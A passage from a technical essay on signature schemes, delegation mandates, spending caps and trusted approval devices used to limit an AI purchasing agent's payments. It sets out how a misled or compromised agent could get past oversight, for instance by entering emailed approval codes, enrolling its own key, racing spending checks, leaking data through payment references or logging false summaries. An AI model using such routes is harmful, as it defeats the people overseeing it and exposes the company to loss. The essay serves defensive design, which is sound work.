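| TALUS, distributed | 2 | Any | Most signers must be honest, and keys expire after a set number of signatures |
| TALUS, with a secure enclave | 1 | Any | Everyone must trust the enclave, and keys expire |

*Mithril* (Celi, Delerue and colleagues, 2026) avoids the joint test by splitting the key into small pieces and giving copies of them to several signers. For example, the key 7 can be split into 5, 9 and 10, which add up to 7 modulo 17. The agent gets 5 and 9, P gets 9 and 10, and Q gets 5 and 10. Each is missing one piece, but any two have all three. The number of pieces grows quickly, and a rule requiring 4 of 6 signers already needs 20. Celi and colleagues report that signing takes less than 20 milliseconds locally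 and less than a second between continents. Mithril can also split an existing ML-DSA key without changing the public key, although the company would again have to trust whoever held the original.

Bienstock, de Castro and colleagues (2026), in *Quorus*, instead have the signers carry out the calculation jointly on their shares, which takes more messages.

TALUS moves the difficult test to a stage before the message arrives, when the signers can discard unsuitable masks. This saves time but leaks a little about the key with every signature. A mask that several signers add together is uneven, just as two dice total 7 more often than 12, so it hides less than a uniform mask. Kao and Chang prove that an attacker can recover the key from about $2^{30}$ signatures in any standard-compatible scheme that reveals such a mask. Because of a second leak, they require a new key after about $2^{14}$,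 or 16,384, signatures. At 400 payments a week, the manufacturer would have to register a new public key with its bank every 41 weeks.

Silence Laboratories' *Pebble* describes Mithril as efficient enough to deploy, but criticizes Mithril's security proof for relying on some heuristics. Silence Laboratories sells a competing design, so its criticism needs independent review. The Mithril and TALUS teams have both told NIST that patents may apply.

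### Keeping the threshold without a threshold signature

Hash-based signatures are also quantum-resistant, but their signing keys are much harder to split. Porechna cites a 2026 result that rules out any threshold protocol that treats the hash function as a black box. The signers would instead have to jointly compute the hash on secrets split among them, which is impractical.

Porechna proposes leaving the signatures alone. Each approver signs the action with an ordinary key of any type, and the approvers also produce a "threshold seal" from shared secrets. The verifier requires both. For each action, the approvers hold shares of two random numbers $k_1$ and $k_2$, which they can use only once. If the action hashes to $x$, the seal is

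$$\sigma = k_1x + k_2.$$

Suppose $k_1 = 5$, $k_2 = 3$ and $x = 6$. Working modulo 17, the seal is $5 \cdot 6 + 3 = 33 \equiv 16$. The agent and Q can compute it without either learning $k_1$ or $k_2$ beforehand. If the agent's shares of $k_1$ and $k_2$ are 7 and 7, and Q's are 11 and 15, the agent contributes $7 \cdot 6 + 7 = 49 \equiv 15$ and Q contributes $11 \cdot 6 + 15 = 81 \equiv 13$. With the Lagrange weights from before, these combine to $10 \cdot 15 + 8 \cdot 13 = 254 \equiv 16$. The approvers reveal their shares along with their contributions, and the verifier compares the shares with hashes recorded at setup.

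A thief who steals two signing keys would pass a check that only counts signatures, but would still lack the shares for the seal. This protection depends on storing the shares apart from the keys, since a thief who takes over a phone that holds both gets both. It also doesn't cover a pending action that the owners of the stolen keys have already approved, because they have revealed their shares for it. Porechna advises freezing such actions when a company discovers a theft.

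The scheme makes it easy to change signature types. P could move to ML-DSA while Q kept an older key, and the seal would still work. But the verifier needs special code, so the manufacturer's bank couldn't check the seal directly. The payment service, or a secure device that holds the bank key, would have to check it and then sign for the bank. The paper, which comes from a company that has published demonstration code, leaves open how to refresh the shares without interrupting approvals.

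### Preparing to replace the scheme

A signature scheme can lose much of its security in a few days. HAWK, a candidate for NIST's next set of quantum-resistant signatures, was one of nine to reach the third round on 14 May 2026. On 28 July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported an attack on HAWK, which had already survived two years of expert review. An AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, found the attack while working with one researcher, in about 60 hours and at a cost of about $100,000.

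Straznickas and Weis show in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* that a hidden symmetry reduces the attacker's problem to one about half the size. For the smallest version, HAWK-256, the expected number of steps to find a key fell from $2^{64}$ to $2^{38}$, a factor of 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to break, and Anthropic found no effect on ML-DSA or other candidates. The HAWK team withdrew the scheme the next day, saying that doubling the key size would make it uncompetitive. Kettle, a threshold version of HAWK, was still among the previews in NIST's third round.

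Nobody had deployed HAWK, so nobody lost money. A company whose approval system depended on it alone would have needed new shares, new signing software for every holder and a new public key at the bank, while payments kept falling due. The manufacturer should therefore store the name of the scheme next to each public key, make sure its payment service can accept both an old and a new scheme during a changeover, and rehearse the change.

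It must also fix in advance which schemes are acceptable. Connolly and colleagues note that FROST doesn't stop an attacker from pushing participants towards a weaker algorithm. If the agent could choose the scheme for each request, a thief could choose a broken one. Changing the list of schemes changes the controls, so it needs the strictest quorum.

### Choosing between multisig and threshold signing

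Like a MuSig2 signature, a threshold signature doesn't show who approved a payment, and a log of partial answers can again mislead. If P and Q pool their shares, 13 and 16, they can work out that the line passes through 10 at position 1, which is the agent's share. They can then make it look as though the agent took part. Having each approver also sign the action hash with a separate key fixes this. *Introducing Pebble* (Lapiha, 2026) describes an extension that instead binds the signers' identities to a standard ML-DSA signature.

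Rules about which roles must sign are also awkward to enforce. FROST accepts any group that reaches the threshold, but the manufacturer wants to require the agent, the checker and one person. The manufacturer could split the key into three parts that are all needed to sign, say $7 = 5 + 9 + 10$, and give the last part to both P and Q. This goes beyond the FROST specification, and nobody could tell from the signing process whether P or Q had approved.

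The manufacturer can use both methods. Its payment service can collect separate signatures, apply the rules by role and keep the record. The manufacturer can then split the bank key between the payment service and a second machine under different administrators, so that a payment needs both shares but the bank still receives one ordinary signature. The second machine must check the approvers' signatures again before it takes part, because otherwise a thief who took over the payment service could get it to help sign any payment and empty the account.

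| | Multisig with separate signatures | Threshold signing |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Each signature identifies the key that made it | The signature doesn't identify the signers, so the company needs a separate record |
| Privacy | The verifier sees the signers' keys and the quorum | The verifier sees one public key and one signature |
| Verifier support | The verifier needs a list of keys and code to count signatures | Any verifier that accepts the underlying signature type will work |
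| Changing signers | The verifier edits its list, and a removed key stops working at once | The holders can make new shares for the same public key, but old shares still work together unless enough holders delete them |
| Rules by role | The verifier can apply any rule and change it later | The rule depends on who holds which shares, and a flat threshold is simplest |

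## Giving an agent limited authority with proxy signatures and mandates

Multisignatures and threshold signatures both need another party every time the agent acts. For small payments that the agent may make alone, the manufacturer would rather give permission once, in a form the payment service can check with each request. Cryptographers have studied this problem as proxy signatures since Mambo, Usuda and Okamoto (1996), whose example was a software company that lets many employees sign on its behalf. Mambo et al. sorted the possible schemes by how much power the delegate receives.

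In full delegation, the principal gives its own private key to the delegate. The delegate can then sign anything, and nobody can tell its signatures from the principal's. Giving an agent its owner's access token has much the same effect.

In partial delegation, the principal derives a proxy key from its private key and gives the delegate only the proxy key. Verifiers can then distinguish the delegate's signatures from the principal's. But Das, Saxena and Phatak point out in *Algorithms and Approaches of Proxy Signature* (2006) that the delegate can still sign any message and can pass the proxy key to someone else.

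In delegation by warrant, the principal signs a statement of who may sign, what they may sign and until when. "Warrant" is the older word for a mandate. In 1997 Kim, Park and Won built the warrant into the proxy key, so the key works only with that warrant.

### A proxy key that depends on the warrant

In an example using the small group from the first section, the manufacturer's private key is 7 and its public key is 34.

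1. The manufacturer writes a warrant that allows payments of up to €500 until the end of the month.
2. It picks a random number, 3, and computes $K = 64^3 = 9$.
3. It hashes the warrant together with $K$. Suppose the result is 5.
4. It computes the proxy key, $7 \cdot 5 + 3 = 38$, which is 4 modulo 17, and sends the agent the warrant, $K$ and the proxy key.

The agent checks that

$$64^4 = 61 = 34^5 \cdot 9.$$

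This is the ordinary Schnorr check, because the pair (9, 4) is a Schnorr signature on the warrant. Unlike in ordinary Schnorr signing, the agent then uses the 4 as a private key. The payment service can work out the matching public key, 61, from the warrant, $K$ and the manufacturer's public key, so nobody has to register a new key.

Suppose the agent signs a payment with the nonce 8 and gets the challenge 4. Its answer is $8 + 4 \cdot 4 = 24$, or 7. The service computes $64^7 = 34$ and $13 \cdot 61^4 = 13 \cdot 66 = 34$ and checks that they match. If a thief changes €500 to €5,000 in the warrant, the hash changes, say to 6. The service then computes the public key as $34^6 \cdot 9 = 14$ instead of 61, and the agent's signature fails.

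The weakness is that the manufacturer knows the proxy key, having computed it. The manufacturer could sign a payment with that key, 4, and blame the agent. This matters if another company runs the agent, or if an investigator wants to know whether the agent or someone in finance made a payment.

The remedy is to mix in a key that only the agent knows. Suppose the agent creates a private key, 2, with the public key $64^2 = 79$. It multiplies its private key by the warrant hash and adds the number it received:

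$$5 \cdot 2 + 4 = 14.$$

The service multiplies the earlier public key by the agent's part, $61 \cdot 79^5 = 61 \cdot 100 = 23$, which equals $64^{14}$. The manufacturer knows the 4 but not the 2, so it can't compute 14. The 4 no longer needs to be secret, so the manufacturer could send it by ordinary email.

This is essentially Kim, Park and Won's scheme. It raises both parties' public keys to the same power, so a principal can register a rogue key that cancels out the agent's, unless the system requires proof of possession of the private key. Boldyreva, Palacio and Warinschi could not prove the original scheme secure (*Secure Proxy Signature Schemes for Delegation of Signing Rights*, 2010). They modified it to give each public key its own exponent, and proved the modified version secure if discrete logarithms are hard to compute and the hash functions behave like random functions.

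### What a secure proxy signature has to prevent

For years, researchers judged proxy signatures against informal lists of properties, such as "strong unforgeability". The lists did not specify whether dishonest parties could collude, which signatures an attacker could request or what counted as a successful attack. Das and colleagues describe a series of papers in 2003 in which most authors broke an earlier scheme and proposed an improvement that others then broke.

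Boldyreva and colleagues replaced the lists with a definition in which the attacker controls every user except one honest user. The attacker can register any public keys, appoint the honest user as a delegate, become the honest user's delegate, read the messages exchanged during these delegations, and request signatures on messages of its choice. Users can also appoint themselves to get a temporary key for a device that might be stolen, and the attacker can steal those keys.

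The attacker wins by producing any one of these forgeries:

- an ordinary signature by the honest user on a message that user never signed
- a proxy signature by the honest user for another principal, on a message the user never signed for that principal
- a proxy signature by the honest user on its own behalf, on a message that it never signed this way and that no stolen temporary key covers
- a proxy signature on the honest user's behalf by someone whom that user never authorised to sign that message.

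The scheme is secure if no efficient attacker has more than a negligible chance of winning. This definition protects an honest agent from a manufacturer that tries to frame it, and an honest manufacturer from a €5,000 payment signed under a €500 warrant.

A warrant in this definition is a test that accepts or rejects one message at a time. It can therefore limit each payment but not the weekly total, which depends on other payments.

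### A certificate does the same job

The manufacturer can also delegate authority without special proxy keys by signing a certificate that contains the agent's public key and the warrant. The agent signs each request with its own private key and attaches the certificate. The payment service checks both signatures and confirms that the warrant allows the request.

Boldyreva and colleagues found that the obvious version of this is insecure. Suppose a purchasing firm runs one agent for both the manufacturer and a competitor, using the same key. The agent signs a €400 payment for the competitor. A thief removes the competitor's certificate, attaches the manufacturer's, and now has a valid payment order from the manufacturer. The remedy for this attack and two others is simple:

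| Attack | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Attach a certificate to an ordinary signature, so that it passes as a proxy signature | Put a different label in front of ordinary messages, certificates and proxy-signed messages before signing |
| Move a proxy signature from one principal's certificate to another's | Include the principal's public key in what the delegate signs |
| Steal a temporary key that a user gave itself, and make that user's ordinary signatures | Create a new key pair for each temporary appointment |

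They proved that, with these changes, the certificate scheme is secure whenever the underlying signature scheme is. It works with any secure signature scheme, so a broken algorithm is easier to replace.

A certificate scheme requires a second signature check. By their count, the modified Kim, Park and Won scheme takes about 1.25 exponentiations to verify, compared with 2.5 for a certificate scheme built from Schnorr signatures. They concede that, strictly speaking, their proof is too loose to justify this efficiency gain. An extra check on 400 payments a week would add very little work for the manufacturer's service, so the certificate is the better choice there.

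A certificate also helps when several delegates must sign together. In a threshold proxy signature, the delegates hold shares of the proxy key, but such schemes have a poor record. Das and colleagues recount that Sun, Lee and Hwang found weaknesses in two early schemes and proposed their own, which other researchers found vulnerable to colluding members. The manufacturer can instead issue a certificate for a public key whose private key the agent and the checker share through FROST, or one that lists their two separate keys and requires both signatures.

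### Mandates for today's agents

People designed mandates for software agents well before language models. In a 2001 scheme by Lee, Kim and Kim, a customer signed a price range, a date and delivery requirements for a program that would shop for them. The scheme's cryptography failed, but current protocols still use the idea of a signed mandate.

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, in September 2025, and the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, has since taken over its standardisation. One example in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* is a user who wants two concert tickets for no more than $1,000, bought as soon as they go on sale. According to AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the purchase then goes as follows:

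1. The agent drafts the user's conditions as two "open" mandates, one for the basket and one for the payment. Both contain the agent's public key.
2. The user reviews and signs them on a trusted screen, which must not depend on a language model.
3. The merchant signs the basket that the agent has put together.
4. The agent signs two "closed" mandates, for that exact basket and that exact payment.
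5. The merchant checks the basket against the user's conditions, and the company that supplies the payment credential checks the payment.

This is delegation by certificate, with the open mandate as the certificate. The payment mandate contains a hash of the merchant's signed basket, which ties it to one purchase without listing the goods. To prevent anyone from identifying the goods by hashing likely baskets until one matches, AP2 requires the merchant to use a randomised signature, which makes the hashed data impossible to guess.

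The other designs enforce limits in different places. Ganesan's Agent Authenticator keeps the agent's keys in a separate program, which checks each request against the mandate before signing it. The service that receives the request checks it again. The person issuing the mandate signs its hash with a passkey. A later section discusses how much this signature proves about the person's approval.

*Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) puts a gateway between the agent and its tools, and the tools accept connections only from the gateway. Each grant in the mandate covers one tool and can limit the values the agent passes to it. The grant also states whether a call it covers runs at once, waits for a person or fails, and can set a quota. The limits use only simple tests, such as a number range or a list of allowed values, so that an auditor can follow every decision. No language model takes part in the decision,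 and any call the mandate doesn't cover fails.

*HDP* (Dalugoda, 2026) describes Human Delegation Provenance, a protocol that records delegation instead of enforcing limits. A signed token holds a person's authorisation, and every agent that passes the task on adds a signed entry. In version 0.1, all entries are signed with the issuer's key, so an entry shows that someone with that key recorded a hand-over, but not which agent made it. A proxy signature would show which agent made it.

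*ERC-8196* (Cronian and Johnson, 2026) specifies a cryptocurrency wallet contract that carries out an agent's transaction only if it fits a policy the owner has registered. The contract must also look up the agent's risk score under a companion standard and refuse the agent if the score is too high.

| Protocol | Main fields | Who enforces them | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 | Agent's key, conditions on the basket and payment, expiry | The merchant and the payment companies | Version 0.2, with sample code |
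| Agent Authenticator | Agent's key, services, actions, actions that need fresh approval, expiry | The program that holds the keys, then the service | Designed but not built |
| Mandato | Principal, agent, tools, limits on inputs, quotas, conditions, validity period | The gateway | Under construction, with no test results |
| HDP | Person, purpose in plain words, data sensitivity, session, expiry, and optionally tools and a maximum number of hand-overs | Other software, if the user adds it | Public code and an individual's draft standard |
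| ERC-8196 | Agent's address, actions, contracts, cap per transaction, optional daily cap, start and expiry | The wallet contract | Final specification |

ERC-8196's "Final" status means that its text is settled, not that wallets use it. A company can experiment with existing code for AP2 and HDP today, but it would have to build much of the Agent Authenticator or Mandato itself.

None of these mandates is enough to determine whether a given request is allowed. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, 2026) distinguishes between evidence that a principal delegated some authority, evidence that a specific request complies with the policy, and evidence of what the system then did. The payment service therefore still needs to check each request, as it does for joint signatures.

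### A mandate for the purchasing agent

The limits below are the ones the manufacturer chose when it sorted the agent's actions.

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Mandate | Number 31 |
| Principal | The manufacturer |
| Delegate | The purchasing agent's public key, created for this mandate |
| Verifier | The manufacturer's payment service and no other |
| Permitted action | Pay an invoice that the service has matched to an open order |
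| Payee | A supplier on the service's approved list, at the account on that list |
| Limit per payment | €500 |
| Limit per payee | €1,500 in any seven days |
| Limit in total | €60,000 in any seven days |
| Payments over a limit | The checker and one finance officer must also sign |
| Payment reference | The invoice number, which the service fills in |
| Further delegation | To other agents, one level down, within these limits |
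| Valid | 7 December 2026 to 3 January 2027 |
| Signatures | Both finance officers and the fixed-rule checker |

The mandate needs approval from the company's strictest quorum because it sets the agent's limits. It doesn't mention bank details, so the agent can never change them with its signature alone.

Suppose supplier 118 has received €1,100 in the past six days and the agent asks to pay it another €480. The agent signs the request together with the mandate number, the manufacturer's public key and a request number it hasn't used before. The service finds that the signatures are valid and the payment is below €500. But the payment would bring the supplier's total to €1,580, so the service sends the request to the checker and finance.

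The service itself must match the invoice to an order. If it relied on a field the agent fills in, a misled agent would write "matched" even when the invoice matched no order. Any other condition in a mandate likewise limits the agent only if the verifier gets the facts from a source the agent doesn't control.

### Passing authority to another agent

The purchasing agent might delegate its packaging invoices to a second agent by signing a new mandate. The second agent presents both the new mandate and the original with each request.

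The new mandate must not allow anything that the original doesn't. Otherwise, a thief who controlled the purchasing agent could make it issue a €50,000 mandate to the thief's own key, bypassing the €500 limit. Racioppi requires each mandate in a chain to keep or reduce the permitted actions and the validity period, and to keep every condition and any requirement for human approval. Ganesan adds that the second agent's key must have at least as much protection as the first mandate requires.

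| Term | Mandate 31 | Valid second mandate | Invalid second mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit per payment | €500 | €300 | €5,000 |
| Payees | Approved suppliers | Approved packaging suppliers | Any account |
| Payments over a limit | Co-signers | Co-signers | The agent alone |
| Last day | 3 January | 18 December | 30 June |

The service refuses the whole mandate if any term is unacceptable. It must also verify every link, because the second mandate carries only the purchasing agent's signature and has no force without the manufacturer's.

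The current version of AP2 does not cover delegation between agents. HDP sets one scope for the whole delegation chain and can limit the number of handovers, but it cannot narrow the scope at each step.

Narrowing each mandate doesn't limit the agents' total spending. Suppose the purchasing agent gives three other agents a weekly cap of €40,000 each. Each cap is below €60,000, but together they allow €120,000 a week. Racioppi lists the interaction between quotas and delegation as an unsolved design question.

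One answer is to charge each payment to every mandate above it. Let $L_i$ be the cap in the $i$-th mandate of the chain, and let $S_i$ be the amount already spent under that mandate and all the mandates that descend from it. The service allows a payment of $x$ only if

$$S_i + x \leq L_i \quad \text{for every } i.$$

If the first agent spends its full €40,000, only €20,000 remains for the other two, whatever their mandates allow. Alternatively, the issuer can deduct each new cap from its own when it signs the mandate. Giving two agents €20,000 each would leave the purchasing agent €20,000. The service then doesn't need to check across the chain when a payment arrives, but the other agents can't spend money that one agent doesn't need.

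### Keeping the running total

A signature on a €60,000 cap is just as valid after the agent has spent €60,000 as before. The verifier has to remember what the agent has spent, and it has to update that figure carefully. Suppose the week's total stands at €59,600 when two requests for €400 arrive together:

1. One process reads the total, adds €400 and gets €60,000, which is within the cap.
2. Before that process records the payment, another reads the same €59,600 and reaches the same result.
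3. Both payments go out, and the true total is €60,400.

A thief who controls the agent can do this deliberately. If 100 such requests are all checked against the old total, the week's total reaches €99,600. In *Provable Authority*, Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) describe the same flaw in limits on human payments. Their employer, ChainIT, sells payment software. Its protocol reserves the money before issuing a single-use permission for one exact payment.

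The manufacturer's service can do the same by checking the cap and reserving the €400 in one indivisible step. The second request would then exceed the cap, so the service sends it to the co-signers. The service records the money as spent when the bank confirms the payment, and releases the reservation if the bank refuses. If the bank's answer gets lost, the service should keep the reservation until someone finds out whether the payment went through, because releasing it too early would let the agent spend the same allowance twice.

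The total also has to cover every place that accepts the mandate. If two payment services each kept their own count, the agent could spend €60,000 through each. Mandate 31 therefore names a single verifier.

In AP2, an agent must not present an open mandate again unless it has received a receipt rejecting the previous attempt. The agent itself has to follow this rule, even though the mandate is meant to restrain it. A misled agent could present the concert mandate to two ticket sellers at once, and neither seller would see the other's sale. The company that supplies the payment credential sees both requests if both use the same card, so it should keep a record of the mandates it has honoured.

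Dalugoda presents offline checking as an advantage of HDP, since a verifier needs only the issuer's public key, the session identifier and the time. Offline checking would be a drawback for a spending cap, because an offline verifier can't check what other verifiers have approved.

A wallet contract handles simultaneous requests more easily, because Ethereum runs transactions one after another, so the contract can check the second request against a total that already includes the first. But the daily cap in ERC-8196 is optional. Cronian and Johnson also define both caps in wei, the smallest unit of Ethereum's own currency. Payments in other tokens usually specify their amount in the attached instructions and transfer no wei, so a contract that compared only the wei value with the cap would allow them at any size.

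### Doing harm inside the mandate

A misled agent can cause a loss without breaking any of these rules. Suppose an approved supplier ships half of each order, bills for all of it, and emails a false delivery note for the full amount. The agent accepts the notes and pays three €490 invoices each week. Every signature is genuine, the invoices match open orders, the account is the right one, and the €1,470 total is within the supplier's limit.

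Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its authority for the wrong party. Racioppi writes that a mandate's constraints "bound authority, not judgment", and that in the worst case a compromised agent uses all the authority its mandate grants. Ganesan also accepts that hidden instructions can still turn an agent against the services its mandate permits.

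The manufacturer could add a condition that the warehouse has recorded the delivery. That would stop this supplier, provided the payment service reads the warehouse's records itself. It would not stop a supplier that delivers the full quantity but in poor quality. Some wishes are hard to turn into a test. The user in AP2's concert example also wants to be close to the main stage, which a merchant can check only if the mandate lists acceptable seats. AP2 lets an unsure merchant ask the user to confirm.

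A permitted action can also carry information out of the company. If the agent could write its own payment references, a hidden instruction in an invoice might make it put a competitor's prices in the reference of a small payment to an approved payee. Mandate 31 prevents this by having the service take the reference from the invoice. Racioppi treats such hidden channels as beyond a mandate's control, and closing them one field at a time works only for the fields somebody has thought of.

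An auditor may not be able to tell from the record that an agent was misled. Dalugoda concedes that a misled agent can add a genuine entry to the chain with a summary that misdescribes what it is doing. The signatures would still be valid all the way back to the person who authorised the task.

The mandate does limit the loss. Mandate 31 lasts 28 days, so even if nobody noticed, a misled agent could by itself send at most €240,000 to the wrong suppliers, and no more than €6,000 to any one of them.

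## Making sure a person made the person's signature

The finance officers' signatures protect the manufacturer only if the officers made them. Suppose the payment service confirms each change of bank details by emailing a six-digit code to the finance inbox, and makes the change once someone enters the code on a web page. The purchasing agent reads that inbox because the invoices arrive there. If a forged invoice misleads the agent, it can request the change, open the email and enter the code. The service receives the same code it would have received from finance officer P.

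An approval button in a browser the agent can operate has the same weakness, as does a signing key on a computer the agent controls. Breckenridge and colleagues found that agents running on many recent models could get past existing approval gates. The service could warn users to keep agents out of their email, but the researchers expect users to ignore this advice for convenience. It is also hard to foresee every way an agent might combine its tools.

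### What counts as a person's approval

The formal model starts with a person, a service and a platform, which is the computer the person works on. Every message between the person and the service passes through the platform. The agent controls the platform completely, so it can read what the person types, change what the person sees and send the service any message. The service is honest and performs exactly the action the person approves.

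A protocol in this model must meet two requirements. Completeness means the service accepts a genuine approval when nobody interferes. Approval-binding means the service never accepts an approval of a request unless the person received that exact request and said yes to it. The agent may open any number of requests at once and choose their contents. It may also interfere during enrolment, when the service learns which key belongs to the person. A protocol therefore fails if the agent can enrol its own key under the person's name.

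Under this definition, P's yes counts even if P didn't read the request. Breckenridge and colleagues set aside how well people understand requests and whether they approve them by habit, which later sections cover. They also assume that the agent can't physically press a button. A determined person could build a machine to press it, but would then struggle to claim that the agent had acted without their knowledge.

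### Why the agent's computer is not enough

Breckenridge and colleagues prove that no complete protocol is approval-binding if all communication passes through the platform. The proof describes an attack that works on any such protocol:

1. The agent asks the service to change a supplier's bank details.
2. The service sends whatever the protocol requires P to see, such as a code, a question or a puzzle. The agent intercepts it, so P sees nothing.
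3. The agent works out what P would send back after deciding to approve, and sends that.
4. The service receives the same messages as in a genuine approval. A complete protocol accepts genuine approvals, so it accepts this one too.

The attack works because P's reply depends only on what P has received, which the agent also has, and on a choice between yes and no, which the agent can supply. A password does not help, because the agent learns it when P types it and can use it for the next request. The proof assumes that P and the service share no secret at the start. If P collected a secret from a bank branch, the branch would be a trusted party outside the agent's reach, and the theorem would not apply.

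If the manufacturer's agent runs on a server that has no connection to P's laptop, the agent doesn't control the laptop, and an ordinary confirmation page on it may be adequate. This fits Kodathala and colleagues' finding that a second device added nothing measurable to a trustworthy confirmation on the first. But the payment service has no evidence that the laptop is clean. If P installs a browser assistant that reads the same malicious email, or a thief takes over the laptop, the service will receive messages that look the same as before.

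### When a trusted device makes approval secure

Suppose P also has a device that the agent doesn't control. A secure protocol then exists if and only if the device has a suitable link to P and another to the service:

- Either the device can show P something the agent can't read, or P can tell the device something the agent can't imitate.
- Either the service can send the device something the agent can't read, or the device can send the service something the agent can't imitate.

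If the link to P is missing, the agent can impersonate P to the device. If the link to the service is missing, the agent can impersonate the device, and the service will enrol a key that the agent generated.

Breckenridge and colleagues write the condition in terms of one-way channels, each with one of four labels. The agent can block or delay messages on every channel.

| Label | What the agent can do on the channel |
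|---|---|
| Insecure (ins) | Read and change messages, and send its own |
| Authentic (auth) | Read messages, but not change them or send its own |
| Confidential (conf) | Send its own messages, but not read the real ones |
| Secure (sec) | Neither read messages nor send its own |

Let $H$ be the human approver, $T$ the trusted device and $S$ the service, and let $\ell_{TH}$ be the label on the channel from the device to the person. A complete and approval-binding protocol exists exactly when

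$$\ell_{TH} \in \{\text{conf}, \text{sec}\} \quad\text{or}\quad \ell_{HT} \in \{\text{auth}, \text{sec}\}$$

and

$$\ell_{ST} \in \{\text{conf}, \text{sec}\} \quad\text{or}\quad \ell_{TS} \in \{\text{auth}, \text{sec}\}.$$

The paper proves that the condition is sufficient by constructing a protocol for each case. In each protocol, the device generates a signing key at enrolment and later signs each request that P approves.

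If the device has an authentic channel to the service, it enrols by sending its public key over that channel. If only the service's channel to the device is confidential, the service sends the device a temporary private key, which the device uses to sign its own new public key. The agent never sees the temporary key, so it can't make the service accept a different public key.

If P has an authentic channel to the device, P approves a change by telling the device to sign it. If the device instead has a screen the agent can't read, it displays the request with a fresh code, which P types into the ordinary computer. The agent then learns the code, but the device accepts it only for that request. To get a different change approved, the agent would need a different code, which appears only on the device's screen.

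The proof assumes that such codes can't be guessed and signatures can't be forged. But real codes are short. If the code had six digits and the device allowed 100 guesses, the agent would succeed one time in 10,000, so the device should allow only a few.

### What the device needs

The service can't observe channels directly. It has to infer them from evidence about the device's screen, its buttons and its key.

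A trusted display is one on which the agent can't fake a request from the device. A hardware wallet's own screen qualifies, but a browser tab doesn't, because an agent that controls the computer can copy the tab's appearance exactly.

A trusted input is one that software can't operate. Physical buttons wired to a secure chip qualify, and so does a phone's fingerprint sensor, which sends its reading to secure hardware rather than to the operating system. An ordinary phone touchscreen doesn't qualify, because phone agents can simulate taps through accessibility tools.

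Pressing a button only signals approval, so P also needs a trusted display that shows what P is approving. A trusted keypad can work without a display because P can enter the new account number on it.

The service also needs evidence that the device holds the enrolled key, since the key might otherwise belong to the agent. Attestation is a signed statement that a genuine device generated the key. The service can check this statement against the manufacturer's public key. The statement can also include the rules that govern the key's use. Attestation can't cover a secret that the service generated and sent to the device, because copies may exist elsewhere.

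Finally, it matters whether the owner can extract the key. Many cryptocurrency wallets let their owners rebuild every key from a written recovery phrase. A careful owner keeps the phrase away from the agent, but the device can't prevent the owner from sharing it.

### Approvers who want to hand over the job

Suppose P is tired of approving payments and wants the agent to do it. If P can give the agent a copy of the key, the agent can sign as P from then on, and the service can't distinguish its signatures from P's. Breckenridge and colleagues call a device's protection weak if it holds only when the approver is honest, and strong if it holds even when the approver tries to delegate to the agent.

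For strong protection, P must not be able to extract the key or lend it to the agent in some other way, such as by enrolling a second device that the agent controls. P must also not be able to turn off safeguards such as the fingerprint check. P can still approve a fraudulent change, but can't escape responsibility by claiming that the agent hijacked the approval.

Weak protection may be enough for a person protecting their own money. A company that requires two people's approval has more reason to want strong protection, because the rule exists partly to restrain the approvers. A regulator that requires human oversight is in a similar position.

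Even strong protection doesn't stop P from handing the device to another person. If P goes on holiday and leaves the device and its PIN with Q, Q can provide both signatures for a change of bank details. A fingerprint or face check at each approval would prevent this, provided only P's fingerprint or face is enrolled. The model has only one person, so the service must separately establish that the device belongs to P.

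### Which devices pass

Breckenridge and colleagues applied these tests to devices and apps in use in 2026, and to Countersign, an app they built. (It is a different system from Kumaresan's *counter-sign* draft.)

| Approval method | Secure if the approver is honest | Secure if the approver wants to delegate | Deciding reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code by text message or email | No | No | The agent can read the code and enter it |
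| Authenticator app that generates codes | No | No | The agent can copy the secret during setup |
| Push approval, such as Duo Mobile | No | No | The agent may be able to enrol its own key |
| World's identity app | No | No | Software can imitate the confirming tap |
| Security key without a screen | No | No | The approver can't see what the key signs |
| Bank card reader with keypad | Yes | No | The approver can lend the agent the card and PIN |
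| Ledger hardware wallet with a purpose-built app | Yes | Yes | It has its own screen and inputs, and an attested key that can't leave |
| Wultra Talisman, a security key with a screen and keypad | Yes | Yes | The same |
| Countersign on Android | Yes | Yes | The service can check the key, the app and the operating system |
| Countersign on iPhone | If iOS is intact | If iOS is intact | The service can't check the operating system |

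When someone sets up an authenticator app, the service displays the secret as a QR code on the computer screen. An agent that reads the QR code can generate the same codes indefinitely without the phone, so the app may not be independent of the computer even though its codes appear on a phone.

Push approval comes closer. Breckenridge and colleagues assessed Duo Mobile in its strongest configuration, with a fingerprint check and with text messages and other fallbacks turned off. Its display and input pass, but its enrolment fails because Duo authorises a new phone with an activation code that appears on the computer, and the agent could use that code to enrol its own key. Recent Android versions of the app seem to send an attestation, but the service that relies on Duo never receives it. A company that trusts Duo to check the attestation, display the right text and report the answer honestly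 could get strong protection on Android, but it couldn't verify that Duo does these things or prove it to an auditor.

The biometrics company iProov has proposed a protocol that would require the same kind of trust. *iProov’s experimental HAPS protocol aims to close governance gaps for AI agents* (McConvey, 2026) describes it as binding a specific action to a provider's assertion that a person was present and approved that action.

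World's app proves that its user is a distinct human being. But in World's approval package for agents, the agent writes the description that the app displays, and the resulting proof doesn't cover that description. Proof that a human was present is of little use to the manufacturer if that person read a false account number.

The bank card reader is the oldest of the devices in the table that work. The customer inserts a bank card, enters the PIN and the transaction details on the reader, and copies the resulting code to the computer. The card's key has no attestation, but the bank knows where the key is because it wrote the key into the card and delivered the card without using the customer's computer. The reader doesn't prevent delegation, because a customer can leave the card in a reader connected to the computer and tell the agent the PIN.

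The manufacturer could borrow the bank's method and enroll ordinary hardware wallets in its own office, where staff could compare the address on each wallet's screen with the one in the payment service. That should replace the missing attestation, provided the wallet can display the full request. An officer could still delegate signing by sharing the wallet's recovery phrase.

### Security keys and passkeys

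A security key is a small device that plugs into a computer or taps against a phone, and signs when its owner touches it. Common models, such as most YubiKeys, have no screen. Their signing keys are attested and can't leave the device, so they meet the half of the condition that concerns the service. They fail the other half because a touch shows that the owner agreed to something, but not what it was.

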